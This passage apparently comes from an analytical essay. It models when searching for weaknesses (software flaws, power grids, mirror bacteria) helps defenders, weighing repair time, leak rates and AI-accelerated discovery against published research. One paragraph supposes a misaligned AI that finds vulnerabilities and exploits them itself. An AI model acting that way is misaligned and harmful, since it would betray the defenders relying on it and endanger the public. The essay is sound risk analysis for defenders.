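Defenders who can repair a weakness in three months can search for it even with fairly poor security, because the search does more harm than good only if the findings would leak more than twice a year. If the repair takes eight years, any leak rate above 1.5 per cent a year makes the search harmful, and few organisations could honestly promise a lower rate.

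In the last case, secrecy makes little difference. Even if the findings never leaked, attackers would have a 39 per cent chance of finding the weakness during the three months of repair. Cutting the repair time to two weeks would reduce the chance to 8 per cent, even counting the risk of leaks. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which studied the Chromium and Firefox browsers, also argues that the longer a patch takes, the more time other people have to find the flaw.

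The ten-year horizon favours searching. If the owner were going to replace the door within a year anyway, the chance without a search would be only 6 per cent. A leak rate above 0.18 a year would then make the search harmful even with a three-month repair.

### Searching during a lead

Attackers' search rates won't stay constant while AI improves. Suppose r is 0.06 for one year, because only the defenders have an AI that can find the weakness easily, and then jumps to 2 when everyone else gets one. Defenders who search at the start and repair within three months leave attackers a 4 per cent chance. If they wait until the end of the year to search, the chance is 44 per cent.

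A lead is useful even if it is shorter than the repair time. If the repair takes 18 months, searching immediately leaves a 70 per cent risk, compared with 96 per cent for searching at the end of the year. Most of the remaining risk comes from the six months after the lead ends.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, reach a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model. In their game, a company decides when to release an AI model, and a defender and an attacker then race to patch or exploit each flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, write an exploit and use it. If both get the AI model at the same time, the attacker keeps the advantage of having fewer steps. The defender does better by getting the AI model first, and neither side gains an advantage if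 it is withheld from both.

A panel of language models estimated the abilities in the game, so the ranking of these options is more credible than the size of the differences between them. The defender in the game can also see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can do.

### Keeping a weakness out of reach

Some weaknesses have no repair, but knowing about them may help defenders keep attackers away. Suppose the knowledge lowers the attackers' rate from r to r′ for the whole Y years, and that publicity or leaks add l a year. The search then helps if (r′ + l)Y is less than rY, so the horizon cancels out:

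l < r − r′

If defenders can cut the rate from 0.06 to 0.01, the search helps as long as it adds less than 0.05 a year. An added rate of 0.02 lowers the ten-year chance from 45 to 26 per cent, while an added rate of 0.1 raises it to 67 per cent. The 0.05 margin is much smaller than the margin with quick repair, and defenders can't widen it by working faster.

For mirror bacteria, r includes the well-meaning scientists who might have built them, so the warning probably made r′ much lower than r. If everyone who might use a weakness is hostile, defenders need another way to lower r, such as controlling a scarce material.

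### When nobody knows how soon attackers would find it

Defenders can estimate how long a repair will take and have some control over leaks, but they often have little idea of r, the rate at which attackers would find the weakness without help. Suppose they think r is either 0.06 a year or zero.

If the repair takes three months and the leak rate is 0.1, searching cuts the risk by 41 percentage points if attackers could find the weakness on their own and adds 2.5 points if they couldn't. The search is therefore worthwhile if the defenders think there is at least a 6 per cent chance that attackers could find it. If the repair takes eight years but the defenders have excellent security, with a leak rate of 0.01, searching cuts the risk by only about two points if attackers could find the weakness and adds almost eight if they couldn't. The defenders would then have to be at least 77 per cent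 confident that attackers could find it.

People who want to search first often argue that nobody can know what attackers will discover. This uncertainty is a good reason to search if the repair is quick, but a reason to hold back if the repair takes years.

### What the model leaves out

For software, the estimate's most important omission is that attackers can learn about flaws from patches. *PoCEvolve* (2026) looked at almost 32,000 published flaws with a link to a public patch and found that in 97.1 per cent of cases, developers had added the fix to the public code before announcing the flaw. The median gap was 18 days, during which an attacker reading code changes could learn of the flaw before most users.

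Installing the patch then takes longer still. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) uses earlier studies to model the race between patches and exploits for flaws that became public before a patch existed. In this model, the share of vulnerable computers peaked at about two-fifths after 55 days, and 8.5 per cent were still vulnerable after a year. Writing patches instantly would have reduced this exposure only slightly, and installing them five times as fast would have reduced it much more, so T should run until people have installed the patch.

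Suppose, in the quick-repair case, that users need another ten weeks to install the patch and that attackers who study it produce exploits at a rate of 2 a year. The chance that attackers get a usable weakness rises from 4 to 36 per cent, which removes most of the benefit of searching. The higher figure overstates the harm, because an exploit developed from the patch works only on computers that nobody has updated. Mosk also found no sign that attackers used the extra flaws that Glasswing's partners disclosed. But AI has made exploits faster to write, so leaving this risk out of the estimate probably makes searching look better than it is.

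The model also treats each weakness separately, although one theft can expose many. Suppose defenders hold 100 findings for three months, each with a leak rate of 0.1 a year. If the findings leak independently, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one gets out. If they are all in one file that leaks at the same rate, there is a 2.5 per cent chance that all 100 get out. The single file is safer if any one weakness would be enough for a catastrophe, but worse if society could survive a few attacks and not a hundred at once. A large file also attracts more capable thieves, so l probably rises with the size of the search, which is a reason not to search very widely.

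New flaws reduce the benefit of any one search. If programmers add flaws as fast as the defenders remove them, the defenders have to keep searching, and each search produces findings that could leak. A fast search can also lengthen T by creating a queue, as in Faghani's backlog model.

Weaknesses also differ in severity, and the worst may well take longest to repair. Suppose a search finds 100 weaknesses, and defenders repair 95 within a month and the other five after eight years. With an r of 0.06 and a leak rate of 0.1, attackers can expect to get about 4.9 weaknesses, including 3.6 of the five that are slow to repair. If the defenders had left those five alone, attackers could have expected to get only about 3.5 in total. If the five are also the most destructive, an average over all 100 would make the search look much safer than it is. However, searching also reduces risk by showing defenders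 which weaknesses are worst, so they can repair those first.

A misaligned mapping AI doesn't have to wait for a leak. If there is a chance m that the AI itself uses what it finds, the chance of an attacker having the weakness after a search becomes:

1 − (1 − m) × exp(−(r + l)T)

In the quick-repair case, m would have to be above 43 per cent to make the search harmful. But for a weakness with an r of 0.001, which attackers have only a 1 per cent chance of finding in ten years, an m of about 1 per cent cancels the benefit, even with a three-month repair and no leaks. This omission matters most for weaknesses that nobody else is likely to find.

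Most of these omissions make searching look better than it is, so defenders should want a leak rate well below the rate at which a search becomes harmful in the model.

### When publishing helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) address part of this problem in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, where they ask when publishing dangerous research helps defenders more than attackers. Publishing is riskier than searching privately because it gives the findings to everyone at once, but whether it helps defenders more depends on similar factors. Publishing does less harm if attackers would have got the knowledge anyway or couldn't use it, and more good if a solution exists and defenders can spread it easily.

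They conclude that publishing software flaws often helps defenders, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch. Their counterexample is a real case like the office block. In 2003, the researcher Matt Blaze showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opened every door. He wrote that the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. T was very long because owners worldwide would have had to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

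Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it. In the small model, anyone who receives a leak can use it, so the model has no such zone. It therefore exaggerates the danger of a leak when the only people skilled enough to use the finding could have discovered it themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe's most useful warning is against counting in r the likelihood that another research group would soon have published the same thing. Researchers often excuse a risky publication this way, but Shevlane and Dafoe think they should instead ask what they would want their whole field to do.

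Suppose five countries have the same weakness in their power grids, each would need eight years to repair its own, and a search by any of them leaks at a rate of 0.1 a year. A country that expects the other four to search will add their leaks to the attackers' own rate of discovery, which raises r from 0.06 to 0.46. The highest leak rate at which its own search is worthwhile then rises from 0.015 to 0.115, so a search that leaks at 0.1 seems worthwhile. But if all five search, attackers have a 99 per cent chance of getting the weakness before the repairs are done, compared with 45 per cent over ten years if none do. A country that can't influence the others may still be right to search, so avoiding this outcome would require the countries to agree not to search.

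### When more searching stops favouring attackers

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, more searching favours attackers at first and defenders later. The model in effect sets T to zero, so within it a search by defenders can never do harm.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also list conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern in any conflict. Full protection at one point must stop an attack there, and defenders must be able to protect every point if they spend enough. If they spend less than that, some gaps must remain for attackers to use. An attack that fails at every point must also fail overall.

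A weakness with no repair fails the first condition, because finding it doesn't stop anyone from using it. If a fifth of weaknesses have no repair, attackers who search thoroughly will find that fifth and be able to use it, however hard defenders search. Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly expect missile defence to favour attackers as both sides add missiles and interceptors. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its missile, an average of two missiles get through when ten are fired, and 20 when 100 are fired.

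It is also doubtful whether defenders can ever search thoroughly enough. In Lohn and Jackson's model, simple automated tools stop finding new flaws within months, but groups of people are still finding more after ten years. More creative AI searchers might therefore keep finding flaws for attackers to use and never run out. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the later, safer phase arrives only if companies invest in defence.

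### What happens if both sides speed up equally

AI could help attackers and defenders equally. In the small model, if AI doubles the rate r at which attackers find a weakness and halves the time T until it is repaired, rT stays the same, and so does attackers' chance of finding the weakness before the repair.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a matching result. It models flaws as a queue that grows as flaws appear and shrinks as defenders patch them or attackers exploit them. If AI makes all of these processes four times as fast, the number of open flaws stays the same, but exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If AI helps only the attackers, exploits rise to 13.23.

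The fourfold rise depends on new flaws also appearing four times as fast. In the example, five flaws appear per unit of time and defenders can patch at most 2.5. If AI quadrupled patching but not the arrival of flaws, defenders could patch up to ten and would keep up. So the result is worrying mainly if AI also leads to much more flawed software.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) shows that speeding up attackers and defenders equally can also do much more damage. In its model, attackers who exploit a flaw attract others, and attacks stay under control only if they grow at a lower rate than defenders find flaws and at a lower rate than defenders patch them. In one example, attacks grow at a rate of 0.15, while defenders find flaws at 0.25 and patch them at an effective rate of 0.20, and the average flaw is exploited 34 times. When AI doubles both sides' abilities,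 the patching rate rises to 1.20, but attacks grow at 0.55 while defenders find flaws at only 0.50, so the average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite.

The average is infinite because defenders overlook rare flaws for a very long time while attackers multiply without limit, which real attackers can't do. The doubling also isn't quite equal, because attackers leave at the same rate as before, so their net growth almost quadruples. But the example shows that either finding or repairing flaws can be the bottleneck, and that improving only the faster of the two may achieve little.

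*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares spending on finding flaws with spending on ending attacks sooner. When attacks are very cheap, the best plan in its example spends all the extra money on ending them sooner, which cuts the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. This is sensible advice for a company that suffers many small break-ins, but it is much less useful against an attack that kills millions of people before anyone can respond, because defenders have to fix the flaw before the attack begins.
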